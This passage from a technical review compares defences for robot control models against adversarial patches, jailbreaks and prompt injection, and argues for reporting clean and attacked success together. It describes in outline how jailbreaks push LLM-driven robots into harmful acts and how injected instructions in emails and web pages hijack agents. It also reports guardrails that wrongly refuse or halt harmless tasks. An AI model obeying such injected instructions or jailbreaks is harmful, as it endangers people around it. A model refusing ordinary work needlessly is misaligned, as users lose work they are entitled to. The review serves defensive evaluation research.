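All of these results depend on which patches the researchers tried. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead offers a guarantee that holds for any patch up to a chosen size, whatever its pattern or position.

The defence uses square masks that together cover the image and overlap enough for at least one to hide the whole patch. Masks that are $M$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart can fully cover any patch up to $M - s + 1$ pixels wide. For example, masks 75 pixels wide that start 38 pixels apart handle patches up to 38 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels square would need 25 of these masks, in five rows of five.

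The computer doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so it looks for an action that stays nearly the same wherever it puts a second mask:

1. It puts one mask on the image and asks the policy for an action.
2. It keeps that mask, adds a second one, and asks again, repeating this for every possible second mask.
3. If all the answers are close to the first, the robot carries out the first action and the query passes. Otherwise, the computer tries a different first mask.
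4. If no first mask passes, the robot carries out the action that showed the least disagreement, and the query fails.

One of the second masks must have covered the whole patch, so an action that passes is close to one the policy produced with the patch hidden. The defence certifies an episode only if every query in it passes.

Two actions count as close if they differ by no more than a tolerance, which the researchers set using clean episodes. For each clean episode they compute a score

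$$S = \max_{q}\,\min_{i}\,\max_{j}\; z_{q,i,j} ,$$

where $z_{q,i,j}$ is the disagreement at query $q$ between the action with mask $i$ alone and the action with masks $i$ and $j$, relative to the usual disagreement for that pair. $S$ is the smallest tolerance at which the whole episode would pass. The researchers then choose a rate $\alpha$ and set the tolerance so that a new clean episode fails certification with probability at most $\alpha$. With 19 calibration episodes and $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the tolerance is the tenth-lowest score.

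### Why the cap isn't a promise about the task

The cap on rejected clean episodes limits only how many episodes have actions that disagree with each other, so it doesn't cap the loss of task success on clean episodes. In a rejected episode, the uncertified robot keeps working and may still finish its task. A certified robot may also fail. If the policy reaches for the wrong bowl whichever masks are on the image, or if the robot never moves, the actions agree and the episode passes.

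Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem covers the consistency of the actions, and that they can guarantee task success only by assuming that any episode with sufficiently consistent actions succeeds. The cap also depends on new episodes resembling the calibration episodes, so it may not hold in a different kitchen.

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5, which allows half of clean episodes to go uncertified. A lower $\alpha$ would reject fewer clean episodes, but it would weaken the certificate by accepting larger disagreements between actions.

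The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites. In the texture attacks, the adversarial pattern covers the surface of an object.

| Policy | Patch: completed | Patch: completed and certified | Texture: completed | Texture: completed and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, further fine-tuned | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
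| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These are high scores for robots under attack, but neither of the paper's main results tables shows clean success with the defence on. That omission matters more here than for a defence that acts only after an alarm, because the robot always acts on a partly masked image, even when nobody is attacking. For the OpenVLA row, the researchers had also changed the model's weights by fine-tuning it on doubly masked images. Its 94% success under attack is far above the 68% that the ordinary model averaged without an attack in the tests by Wang, Xu and Li. To measure any loss of clean success, evaluators would also have to test the fine-tuned model with the masks switched off.

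On a physical robot running π0.5, the undefended policy completed nine of ten clean trials and four of ten trials with a patch. The defended policy completed six of ten with the patch, three of them certified. The results table again includes no clean trials with the defence on.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the masks do reduce skill. Larger masks lowered the success rate with the defence on, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, because they hid more of what the robot needed to see. A developer can use smaller masks, but must then place them closer together, which steeply increases the number of calls to the model.

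| Mask width, for patches of up to 38 pixels | Share of image hidden by one mask | Masks needed | Fewest calls for a certified query | Most calls for any query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 pixels | 11% | 25 | 27 | 651 |
| 56 pixels | 6% | 100 | 102 | 10,101 |

These counts follow from the published procedure for an image 224 pixels square. With $K$ masks, the computer calls the policy once on the plain image, up to $K$ times with one mask and up to $K^2$ times with two. At the 265 milliseconds that OpenVLA needed per action in the RECLAIM tests, 27 calls in a row would take seven seconds and 651 would take almost three minutes. Running calls in parallel or using a policy that issues several actions at a time would shorten this, but a developer would still have to choose between hiding more of the scene and making the robot wait longer.

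### Compressing or blurring the image

The defences that need the least computation apply the same filter to every image to try to destroy the fine detail in an adversarial pattern. They take very little time and raise no alarms, but they also remove detail that the robot may need.

Wang, Han and colleagues, who ran the printed-patch experiment with the ranch dressing, tested JPEG compression and blurring as defences against their attack on OpenVLA in simulation. Average task success under attack was 19.0% with no filter, 20.8% with compression and 19.8% with blurring.

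They didn't measure clean success under either filter, so it's unclear why the filters helped so little. Perhaps the patch still worked after filtering, or perhaps the filters weakened it but also made the objects harder to see, and the two effects cancelled out. With blur, failures fell from 90.7% to 86.2% on the Object suite but rose from 72.8% to 75.3% on Goal. The rise could be due to chance or to the blur removing useful detail.

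### Checking plans and refusing instructions

Some robots take their plans from a language model, which chooses from a list of skills such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the cup". The usual attack on these robots is a jailbreak, an instruction worded to make the model carry out a harmful request. The models' training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot.

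Developers therefore add a separate check while the robot runs. Under attack, the robot should not do what it was told, so a checker that refused everything would score perfectly on attacks. The loss in ordinary performance is the share of harmless tasks that the robot wrongly refuses or fails because of the check.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a checker called RoboGuard. A second language model receives general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, but not the user's instruction, so the user can't manipulate it. It turns the rules into precise constraints, such as "never go to the area where the person is standing". An ordinary program then tests the robot's plan against these constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them with a safe one.

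In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of harmful requests that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. When attackers could tailor their attacks to the guarded robot, the share was between 2.5% and 5.2%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but a checker that wrongly blocked 10% of safe tasks would still allow all ten about a third of the time. The safe tasks, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A harder test would include safe requests that sound dangerous, such as fetching a hammer to hang a picture.

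RoboGuard did much less well in an independent test. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six checkers in a simulated household with 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner, jailbroken robots caused the intended harm in 47.7% of unsafe episodes with no checker and 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard failed to step in at all in 82% of unsafe episodes. The hazards included fires and electric shocks, whereas the original experiments used rules about privacy, physical harm and dangerous areas. There was also a trade-off between blocking harm, completing safe tasks and speed, and no checker was best at all three.

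A defence that accepts or rejects a whole instruction can also block the harmless parts. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, give the example of an instruction that includes leaving an oven on with its door open and putting an oven mitt on the counter. One existing checker refused the whole instruction, while RoboGuard allowed the harmful oven step. Their system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones and plans for the rest.

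With RuleGraph, the robot carried out no harmful requests in either of two tests. It succeeded on 83.5% of 97 long instructions that mixed harmful and harmless parts, so it failed to do the legitimate work in about 16 of them. It scored 98.6% on RoboGuard's benchmark, but that benchmark consists mostly of attacks, so the score is weak evidence of how well the robot does ordinary work.

Simple rules can stop a robot needlessly as well. In Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, the robot may drive forward a distance $d$ only if

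$$l(\theta) - d \ge d_{\text{safe}}$$

for every direction $\theta$ within a set angle of straight ahead, where $l(\theta)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. If a door frame stands half a metre away within that angle and the safety distance is 0.3 metres, the rule rejects any move longer than 0.2 metres, even when the doorway is wide enough. The language model can try again three times, after which the mission counts as failed. The robot with certified steering had similar trouble in a narrow hallway. The researchers acknowledge that their defence may be too cautious in low-risk settings.

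These checks take time too. With the full defence, the average response time under attack rose from about 5.6 seconds to between 6.6 and 7.1 in simulation, but the increase was less than 0.1 seconds on a physical robot. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) describes a second language model that compares each command with the user's request. This check lowered the success rate of a backdoor attack from 83% to about 20% while clean accuracy stayed similar, but the added delay may make it unsuitable for robots that have to react quickly.

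Clean success counts a wrongful refusal and a failed attempt as the same loss, but users may not. *CATWAY* (2026) cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. But a failed attempt can do damage that a refusal avoids, such as dropping a glass. The timing of the check also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that checkers that examine each action as it comes intervene only after the robot has carried out part of the plan. A false alarm at that point could leave a harmless task half finished, with a pan on a hot stove.

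## Why report both numbers instead of one combined score?

A developer can install only one policy on a robot, and two numbers don't always show which to choose. In the invented example, defence X scored 80% clean and 60% attacked, while defence Y scored 94% clean and 58% attacked, so each is better on one number. A combined score would rank them. To calculate it, the developer has to state how much attacks matter, which makes it harder to favour a preferred defence by quoting only its better number.

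The best candidate is expected success, the share of all episodes that the robot completes when attackers strike in some of them. If $q$ is the share of episodes with an attack, $c$ is clean success and $a$ is attacked success, then

$$E = (1-q)\,c + q\,a .$$

This score avoids the faults of the gap and the retained share. For any $q$ between 0 and 1, it falls whenever clean or attacked success falls, and a robot that never moves scores zero. With attacks in 10% of episodes, Y scores 90.4%, the undefended policy 86.5% and X 78.0%. A robot with X would therefore complete fewer tasks than one with no defence, even though X beat Y on nearly every robustness measure.

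### The break-even share

Write $K$ for the clean cost and $G$ for the attacked gain. In the $1-q$ of episodes without an attack, the defence loses $K$. In the $q$ with one, it gains $G$. The defended robot completes more tasks overall when

$$q\,G > (1-q)\,K , \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{K}{K+G} .$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even share. For Y it is 1/(1 + 48), or 2%, and for X it is 15/(15 + 50), or 23%.

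The transferred defence lowered π0's clean success on the Long suite by 5.2 points and raised its attacked success by 38.6 points, so its break-even share of attacked episodes is 5.2/43.8, or about 12%. If attackers strike in 1% of episodes, the defended policy completes 75.8% of tasks overall and the undefended one 80.5%. If they strike in half, the defended policy completes 73.6% and the undefended one 56.9%.

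*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes much the same argument in words: any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when an attack is very unlikely and an error under attack would do little harm. The formula also gives an owner a number to compare with the risk at a particular site.

### Attackers choose when to strike

An engineer can look up how often it rains where a robot will work, but how often the robot is attacked depends on what attackers decide, and a defence can change their decision. The break-even formula uses the same attack rate $q$ for both policies, which is wrong if attackers give up on defended robots.

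If attackers targeted an undefended π0 in 20% of episodes but never targeted a defended one, the undefended robot would complete 71.4% of its tasks and the defended one 75.8%. The defended robot's owner would see no attacks and conclude that the attack rate $q$ was zero. The owner might then remove the defence to regain 5.2 points of clean success. Attackers would start targeting the robot again, and its task success would fall by 4.4 points to 71.4%.

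Attackers can also switch methods. On the Goal suite, the combined update that Zhang and colleagues added to OpenVLA has a break-even share of 7.5% against the type of patch used to train the defence, but 71% against patches that attract the model's attention. An attacker who knew this would use the second type, so a score based on the first would greatly overstate the defence's value.

An average also hides how attacks cluster. An attack rate of 5% could mean that one episode in twenty is attacked, or that a printed patch stops every robot in a warehouse for one working day a month.

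There seem to be no good data on $q$ for robots. Liu and colleagues counted 58 studies of attacks in their survey of embodied-agent security, but warn that such counts measure researchers' attention, not the probability of a real-world attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers who study an attack for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which someone would carry it out. Such a description would at least give a rough range for $q$, though the range would differ between a robot in a locked factory and a delivery robot on the pavement.

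### Failures that do different amounts of harm

Expected success counts every failed episode the same, whether the robot drops a cup, hits someone or stops safely.

An owner can correct for part of this. If a failure under attack does $r$ times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the defence reduces total harm when

$$q > \frac{K}{K + r\,G} .$$

For the π0 defence, the break-even share falls from 12% to 1.3% if failures under attack are ten times as harmful as ordinary failures. It rises to 57% if they are a tenth as harmful, perhaps because the robot usually freezes. Two owners who agree about the attack rate could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to use the defence.

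One ratio isn't enough if the defence changes how the robot fails. An undefended robot might fail 90 of 100 attacked episodes, 30 of them by collision. A defence that turned every collision into a safe stop but rescued none of the tasks would have an attacked gain of zero. It wouldn't raise expected success at any $q$, even though it would prevent all 30 collisions. An owner needs a count of each kind of failure to see that benefit.

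### Two policies with the same score

Publishing only expected success means choosing $q$ for every reader. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of clean episodes and 40% of attacked ones, and another succeeds in 80% of both. At $q = 20\%$, each has an expected success of 80%. A factory that expects attacks in 1% of episodes should prefer the first policy, which would complete 89.5% of tasks instead of 80%. If attacks occurred in half of all episodes, the first policy would complete only 65%, so the second would be better.

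Neither owner could work this out from the published 80%, because many pairs of clean and attacked success rates give the same score. Readers could recover both rates from scores at two different values of $q$, but reporting the rates directly would take no more space.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Some comparisons don't need a value for $q$. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good both with and without an attack, and better in at least one of the two cases. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier. An owner who cares only about these two success rates can discard the dominated policies.

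The four π0 policies that Zhang and colleagues tested on the Long suite make a small example.

| π0 policy | Clean success | Attacked success | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 81.0% | 32.8% | |
| Adversarially fine-tuned on all four suites | 78.6% | 72.6% | 6% |
| Combined update from two other suites | 75.8% | 71.4% | 12% |
| Update from the Spatial suite alone | 71.0% | 63.6% | 25% |

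The fine-tuned policy dominates the one with the combined update, which dominates the one with the Spatial update. Only the undefended and fine-tuned policies are on the frontier, and the fine-tuned policy completes more tasks overall than the undefended one when attackers attack more than about 6% of episodes.

With 500 episodes per figure, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 14 more clean episodes and 6 more attacked episodes than the combined update, and differences that small could easily be chance. The combined update also saves training time, which neither column measures.

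The frontier can include a policy that expected success would never select. Suppose a fifth policy scored 79.5% clean and 45% attacked. None of the four dominates it. But it beats the undefended policy only when $q$ is above 11%, and by then the fine-tuned policy, which overtakes it at about 3%, is better than both. An owner who could tolerate a clean loss of two points and no more might still want the fifth policy. (Pass marks of this kind need rules of their own.)

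Whether one policy dominates another can depend on the strength of the attack. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) studies models that locate a robot by matching its camera image to photographs taken at known positions. At an attack budget of 2/255, the paper's method was about as accurate under attack as ordinary adversarial training and about ten points more accurate on clean images. At 4/255, ordinary adversarial training was 6 to 9 points more accurate under attack, so neither method dominated. Ordinary adversarial training would give more correct answers overall only if more than half of the robot's queries were attacked at that higher strength. The paper reports the whole trade-off curve instead of a single setting, so readers can make such comparisons themselves.

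Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* addressed the same difficulty earlier, for classifiers whose users don't know exactly how common each class will be or how serious each kind of error will be. Its method keeps the classifiers that would be best under some conditions and combines them into a hybrid that does at least as well as the best available one under any conditions. A robot developer could similarly keep the policies on the frontier and choose among them when the robot's workplace, and so its likely $q$, is known. To do this, the developer needs both numbers for each policy.

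### When the worst case matters most

For some robots, average success is the wrong thing to maximise. If a robot moves containers of toxic waste, one successful attack could do more harm than years of failed pick-ups. Its owner may accept a lower clean success rate in return for a guarantee of robustness to attack.

The argument holds even if nobody will attack the robot. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately might succeed. If a capable attacker tries and fails to break the system, there is good reason to think that bad luck won't break it either. On this view $q$ doesn't matter, because the attack is used to find rare accidents.

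An owner who cares mainly about attacks still needs to know how often the robot succeeds in ordinary conditions. A robot that completes 60% of its tasks in those conditions can't guarantee success in more than 60% under attack. Ordinary failures can also be dangerous, and people may switch off a defence that makes a robot fail too often.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) gives an example with several robots that must find paths without blocking each other. The undefended policy succeeded in 95.8% of clean trials and 2.5% of trials in the worst of 21 attack settings. Adversarial training raised clean success to 96.7% and the worst result to 59.2%. Adding training for certified robustness gave 95.0% clean success and 77.5% in the worst setting.

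Two other defences, which the researchers added after training, had the largest certified radii, meaning their guarantees covered the largest changes to the observations. One reached 0.207, compared with 0.141 for the version trained for certification. But with no attacker present, both succeeded less than 60% of the time. An owner who compared only the certified radii would have chosen one of these two. The other defences barely reduced success without an attacker, so most of the drop wasn't necessary to resist these attacks, although it may have been necessary for the larger radius.

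Choosing by attacked success alone is the same as setting $q$ to 1, which in the invented example means choosing X over Y. Someone choosing a waste-handling robot might accept X's extra clean failures, but they should know about them.

### How other fields report defences

Liu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, recommend measuring the reduction in attacks and the loss on harmless tasks together, because a defence that always refuses to act has little practical value. They also ask researchers to report the rate of false stops, the delay, how often the defence intervenes, how often the robot recovers and how much computing power the defence uses. If one model plans and another checks the plan, researchers should state whether the same attack could fool both.

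Researchers who study software agents already report three numbers. These agents read emails and web pages and use tools such as a calendar or a bank account. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. They measure:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack
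- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- targeted attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which it does what the attacker wanted

Debenedetti and colleagues report benign utility, utility under attack, and attack success rate. The first two correspond to clean and attacked success. They plot benign utility against each of the other two measures and mark the Pareto frontier between benign utility and utility under attack. They found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign that a model is less capable.

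Guards for these agents vary widely in how much ordinary work they prevent. In *CT0* (2026), which tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 in 64 attempts, but the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 23 to 13. Another guard did better on both measures, allowing only 2 successful attacks while the agent still completed 22 harmless tasks. A guard that searched for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

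The attacker's success rate can also reveal a benefit that the other two numbers don't show. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a set of rules before the agent can make it. In tests with four models on two benchmarks, agents completed fewer attacked tasks with ActGov than without it in all eight cases, and fewer clean tasks in seven. No value of $q$ would justify the defence by expected success.

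With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro on the AgentDyn benchmark, ActGov cut the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7%, but task success also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0% without attacks and from 72.9% to 51.1% under attack. If attackers strike in 10% of episodes, these losses are worthwhile only when a successful attack does at least 22 times as much harm as a failed task. That could be true if the attacker empties a bank account. Two other defences in the same test, CaMeL and ACE, cut the attack success rate to zero, but the agents using them completed no tasks.

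*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the standard leaderboard for image classifiers. The leaderboard lists each model's clean accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack, and the accompanying software returns both numbers together. When the paper was published, the top model for small photographs had 92.2% clean accuracy and 66.6% accuracy under attack.

These two columns describe only the defended model, so a reader can't tell how accurate it would have been without the defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up that undefended baseline for 186 defended models on the leaderboard. The defended models' clean accuracy averaged 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below the baselines, depending on the dataset and type of attack. About half the baselines came from a related design rather than the same one, and all came from other people's training runs, so these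 gaps don't measure the effect of the defence alone. Bunzel keeps the loss and the benefit separate because the trade-off has two dimensions.

Some robot studies report success rates for both the defended and undefended robots, with and without attacks, as Wang and colleagues did in simulation. Several others, including the study by Lu and colleagues, leave out the defended robot's success rate without attacks.

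### A minimal reporting table

The table below brings together the four cells and the survey's list of side effects, using the combined update for π0 as an example. The simulated results are for the Long suite, and the physical ones cover four tasks. A table like this also needs a description of the attack, including its size and what the attacker knows about the defence.

| What to report | Undefended policy | Defended policy |
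|---|---|---|
| Clean success, simulation | 405 of 500 | 379 of 500 |
| Clean success on each simulated task | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attacked success, patches made for the undefended policy | 164 of 500 | 357 of 500 |
| Attacked success, new patches made for the defended policy | Not applicable | Not reported |
| Clean success, physical robot | 272 of 400 | Not reported |
| Attacked success, physical robot | 81 of 400 | 183 of 400 |
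| Failures by kind (collision, drop, wrong object, safe stop, out of time), clean and attacked | Not reported | Not reported |
| How often the attacker's own goal is met | Not applicable: the patch only disrupts | Not applicable |
| False stops in clean episodes | Not applicable | None: the defence never stops the robot |
| Time per action | Not reported | Should be unchanged: only parameter values differ |
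| Human interventions and recoveries, physical robot | Not reported | Not reported |

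## Which acceptance rules catch a loss of ordinary success, and how many trials do they need?

A full reporting table does not show how large a loss of ordinary success is too large. Evaluators should set a rule for this before testing, because those who decide after seeing the results can usually find a reason to accept the defence they already prefer.

### Four rules and what they let through

Take the invented developer again, with ten tasks and an undefended policy that succeeds in 95% of clean episodes on every task and 10% of attacked ones. There are now four candidates:

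- Defence V scores 93% clean on every task and 55% under attack.
- Defence W scores 94% clean on every task and 12% under attack, so it does almost nothing.
- Defence X scores 80% clean on every task and 60% under attack.
- Defence Y scores 97% clean on nine tasks and 67% on the tenth, which averages 94%, and 58% under attack.

| Rule | V | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success of at least 75% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
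| Average clean cost of at most 3 points | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Average clean cost of at most 3 points, and at most 5 on any task | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Both of those caps, and an attacked gain of at least 20 points | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An evaluator needs both a floor on clean success and a cap on how far clean success can drop. The floor alone accepts X because it doesn't account for how well the robot worked before. A higher floor would reject X, but no single floor suits every robot. The cap alone can accept a robot that was poor to begin with. For example, the combined update took OpenVLA from 53.8% to 52.2% on the Long suite, which meets a 3-point cap, but the robot still failed in almost half its episodes.

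The cap on each task catches losses like Y's, which an average hides. Requiring a gain also rules out W, which does no harm but has no benefit.

Even a defence that passes the strictest rule in the table can lower overall task success. One that barely passes, losing 3 points of clean success and gaining 20 points under attack, completes more tasks overall only if attacks occur in more than 3/23 of episodes, or 13%. An owner who expects attacks in 5% of episodes and requires a 20-point gain should cap the loss of clean success at about one point.

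A cap can also fail when it is applied repeatedly. If a developer updates the defence five times and compares each version only with the one before, five losses of 3 points can lower the robot's success rate from 95% to 80% without breaking the rule. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes the same danger in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep". Developers can avoid this by keeping the original undefended policy and comparing every version with it.

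### ROBOGATE, a gate for robot policies in general

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, gives a complete set of thresholds for industrial pick-and-place robots, tested in simulation. A policy has to meet all five.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Grasp success rate | At least 0.92 |
| Cycle time (average length of an episode) | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Drop rate | At most 0.03 |
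| Rate of missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline |

Kim didn't design ROBOGATE for adversarial defences. Ten of its 68 scenarios are labelled "adversarial", but they involve dim light, clutter, a slippery surface or a moving disturbance, not an attacker trying to make the robot fail. A developer could still adapt it by using the undefended policy as the baseline and also requiring a gain in success under attack.

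The thresholds would then catch several kinds of loss. Suppose a defence lowers grasp success from 98% to 93% because the gripper misses more often. The defended policy still meets the 0.92 minimum for success, but its misses rise from 2% to 7%, far above the limit of 1.2 times the baseline. The limit on cycle time would catch a defence that makes the robot wait, provided the measured time includes computation.

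ROBOGATE also has a combined "Confidence Score" out of 100, which shows why hard thresholds are useful. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a VLA that Kim had fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, completed none of the 68 scenarios but still scored 49 because it finished quickly and never collided. The gate rejects it at the first threshold. The same model had completed 97.65% of episodes on the Spatial suite, so a policy can easily meet a minimum success rate in one simulator and fail completely in another.

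A gate this small can pass a bad policy by chance. With 68 scenarios, the floor of 0.92 requires at least 63 successes. A policy with a true success rate of 85% would reach 63 about one time in twenty, and a robot that collides in 2% of episodes would complete all 68 without a collision about one time in four. Kim also recommends monitoring after installation, with a warning when success over the last 100 cycles falls by 5%. A robot with a steady success rate of 95% would set off that warning by chance in about 3% of 100-cycle windows.

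### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

If a paper reports that a defence made no significant difference to clean success, this means only that the test did not detect a loss, and a small test can miss even a large one. With the RECLAIM defence, OpenVLA's clean successes on the Long suite fell from ten in 20 trials to six in 20. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a gain of about 10 percentage points to a loss of about 50.

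Medical researchers have often concluded that treatments were equivalent because a test for a difference was non-significant. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers made this mistake.

Clinical trials now deal with this through a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. For a robot defence it works like this:

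1. Before testing, the evaluators fix a margin $\Delta$, the largest clean cost they will tolerate.
2. They run the undefended and defended policies without an attack and calculate the clean cost $\hat K$ and its standard error $SE$, which measures how much $\hat K$ would vary if they repeated the test.
3. They accept the defence only if the largest plausible cost is below the margin:

$$\hat K + 1.645\,SE < \Delta .$$

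The factor 1.645 gives a 5% one-sided error, so a defence whose true loss of ordinary success equals the margin passes only one time in twenty. Under a plain cap on the measured loss, it would pass about half the time. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) allows an error of only 2.5%, which raises the factor to 1.96.

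A short test now counts against the defence, because fewer episodes mean a larger standard error. In a very large test, a defence can be significantly worse and still pass. If clean success fell from 95% to 94% with 5,000 episodes for each policy, the loss would be too large to attribute to chance, but the largest plausible loss would be only 1.75 percentage points.

### Choosing the margin

There is no formula for choosing the margin. Axelsson suggests asking what the smallest difference is that would make someone keep the old treatment. He also argues that if researchers would call a difference important when a new treatment wins, they should call it important when the treatment loses. VLA researchers often present a gain of a point or less on LIBERO as progress, so they would find it hard to defend a 5-point margin on the same benchmark.

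The same margin also matters more for a policy that rarely fails. A five-point drop in success rate doubles the failures of a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, but adds only about a sixth to those of one that succeeds 68% of the time.

The European Medicines Agency discourages changing a margin after the trial, because nobody can then show convincingly that the results didn't influence it. It also rejects two reasons for setting a wide margin. One is that a feasible trial would be too small to support a stricter margin, in which case the researchers should admit that they can't show what they wanted to. The other is that the new treatment is expected to have advantages elsewhere. By the same reasoning, expecting a defence to do well under attack doesn't justify planning to allow a larger loss of ordinary success. The developer can consider the gain under attack once they have measured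 it.

### A test that can't see the loss

More trials won't help if the tasks don't need the skill that the defence has damaged. This is why the LIBERO tasks mostly didn't reveal the loss of colour in the first spotlight defence. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. Low assay sensitivity makes a good treatment harder to prove in a superiority test, but it makes a bad treatment easier to accept in a non-inferiority test.

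LIBERO may be as insensitive to language as it was to colour. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a small policy, with about 90 million parameters, that looked up a learned code for each task instead of processing the instruction. It succeeded in 99.0% of episodes on the Spatial suite, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. A policy could therefore lose its ability to follow unfamiliar wording because of a defence and still pass a strict clean test on LIBERO.

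Drug researchers can check a trial's sensitivity by adding a placebo group, which should do worse. Robot evaluators could similarly add a policy they know is damaged, such as OpenVLA-OFT with the doubled defence update, which lost 10.8 points on the Goal suite. If a test can't detect the difference between that policy and the undefended one, it shouldn't be used to accept other policies.

### How many episodes does a margin need?

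Suppose evaluators run $n$ episodes for each policy. Let $c_u$ and $c_d$ be the true clean success rates of the undefended and defended policies, as fractions. The usual formula, which *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives for medical devices, is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[c_u(1-c_u)+c_d(1-c_d)\big]}{\big(\Delta-(c_u-c_d)\big)^2} .$$

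Here $\alpha$ is the chance of accepting a defence whose loss of ordinary success equals the margin, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of accepting a defence whose true success rate is $c_d$. With a 5% one-sided error and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

Planners conventionally assume that the two treatments are equally good, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* notes. If both policies succeed with probability $c$, the formula becomes

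$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 2c(1-c)}{\Delta^2} .$$

At 95% success and a 5-point margin, this is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0025, or about 235 episodes per policy.

| Clean success of both policies | Episodes per policy, 5-point margin | Episodes per policy, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 235 | 1,470 |
| 90% | 445 | 2,780 |
| 68% | 1,080 | 6,730 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes needed. Success rates near 50% need more episodes than high ones because each outcome is less predictable. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as success approaches 0% or 100%. The statistical program *artbin* uses a slightly different test and gives 457 episodes instead of 445 for 90% success and a 5-point margin.

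These numbers are optimistic. With 80% power, a harmless defence still fails the test one time in five. The numbers also rise steeply if the defence slightly lowers success. With a true loss of one point, a 2-point margin at 95% success needs about 6,420 episodes per policy instead of 1,470.

The 68% row matches the physical arm running π0, which succeeded in 68.0% of clean trials without a defence. At two minutes a trial, including putting the objects back, running 1,080 trials for each of the two policies would take 72 hours in total.

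Showing a gain under attack takes far fewer trials, because the gains are usually large. For defence V, which raises attacked success from 10% to 55%, about 35 attacked episodes per policy would be enough to show a gain of more than 20 points. On the physical arm, where attacked success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, about 105 trials per policy would have been enough to show a gain of more than 10 points. Splitting the defended robot's 400 trials equally between attacked and clean ones would still have given strong evidence of the gain, and some evidence about any loss of ordinary success.

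### What common test sizes can resolve

In the next table, the third column shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the measured difference. The last column gives the smallest margin that a harmless defence would meet four times in five.

| Episodes per policy | Clean success | 95% interval on the difference | Smallest workable margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | ±9.3 points | 11.8 points |
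| 100 | 94% | ±6.6 points | 8.4 points |
| 500 | 95% | ±2.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 2,000 | 95% | ±1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 400 | 68% | ±6.5 points | 8.2 points |

One LIBERO suite of 500 episodes is therefore enough to test a 5-point margin, but not a 2-point margin unless clean success is very high or the defended policy happens to do better. All four suites together are barely enough to test a 2-point margin on success averaged across them.

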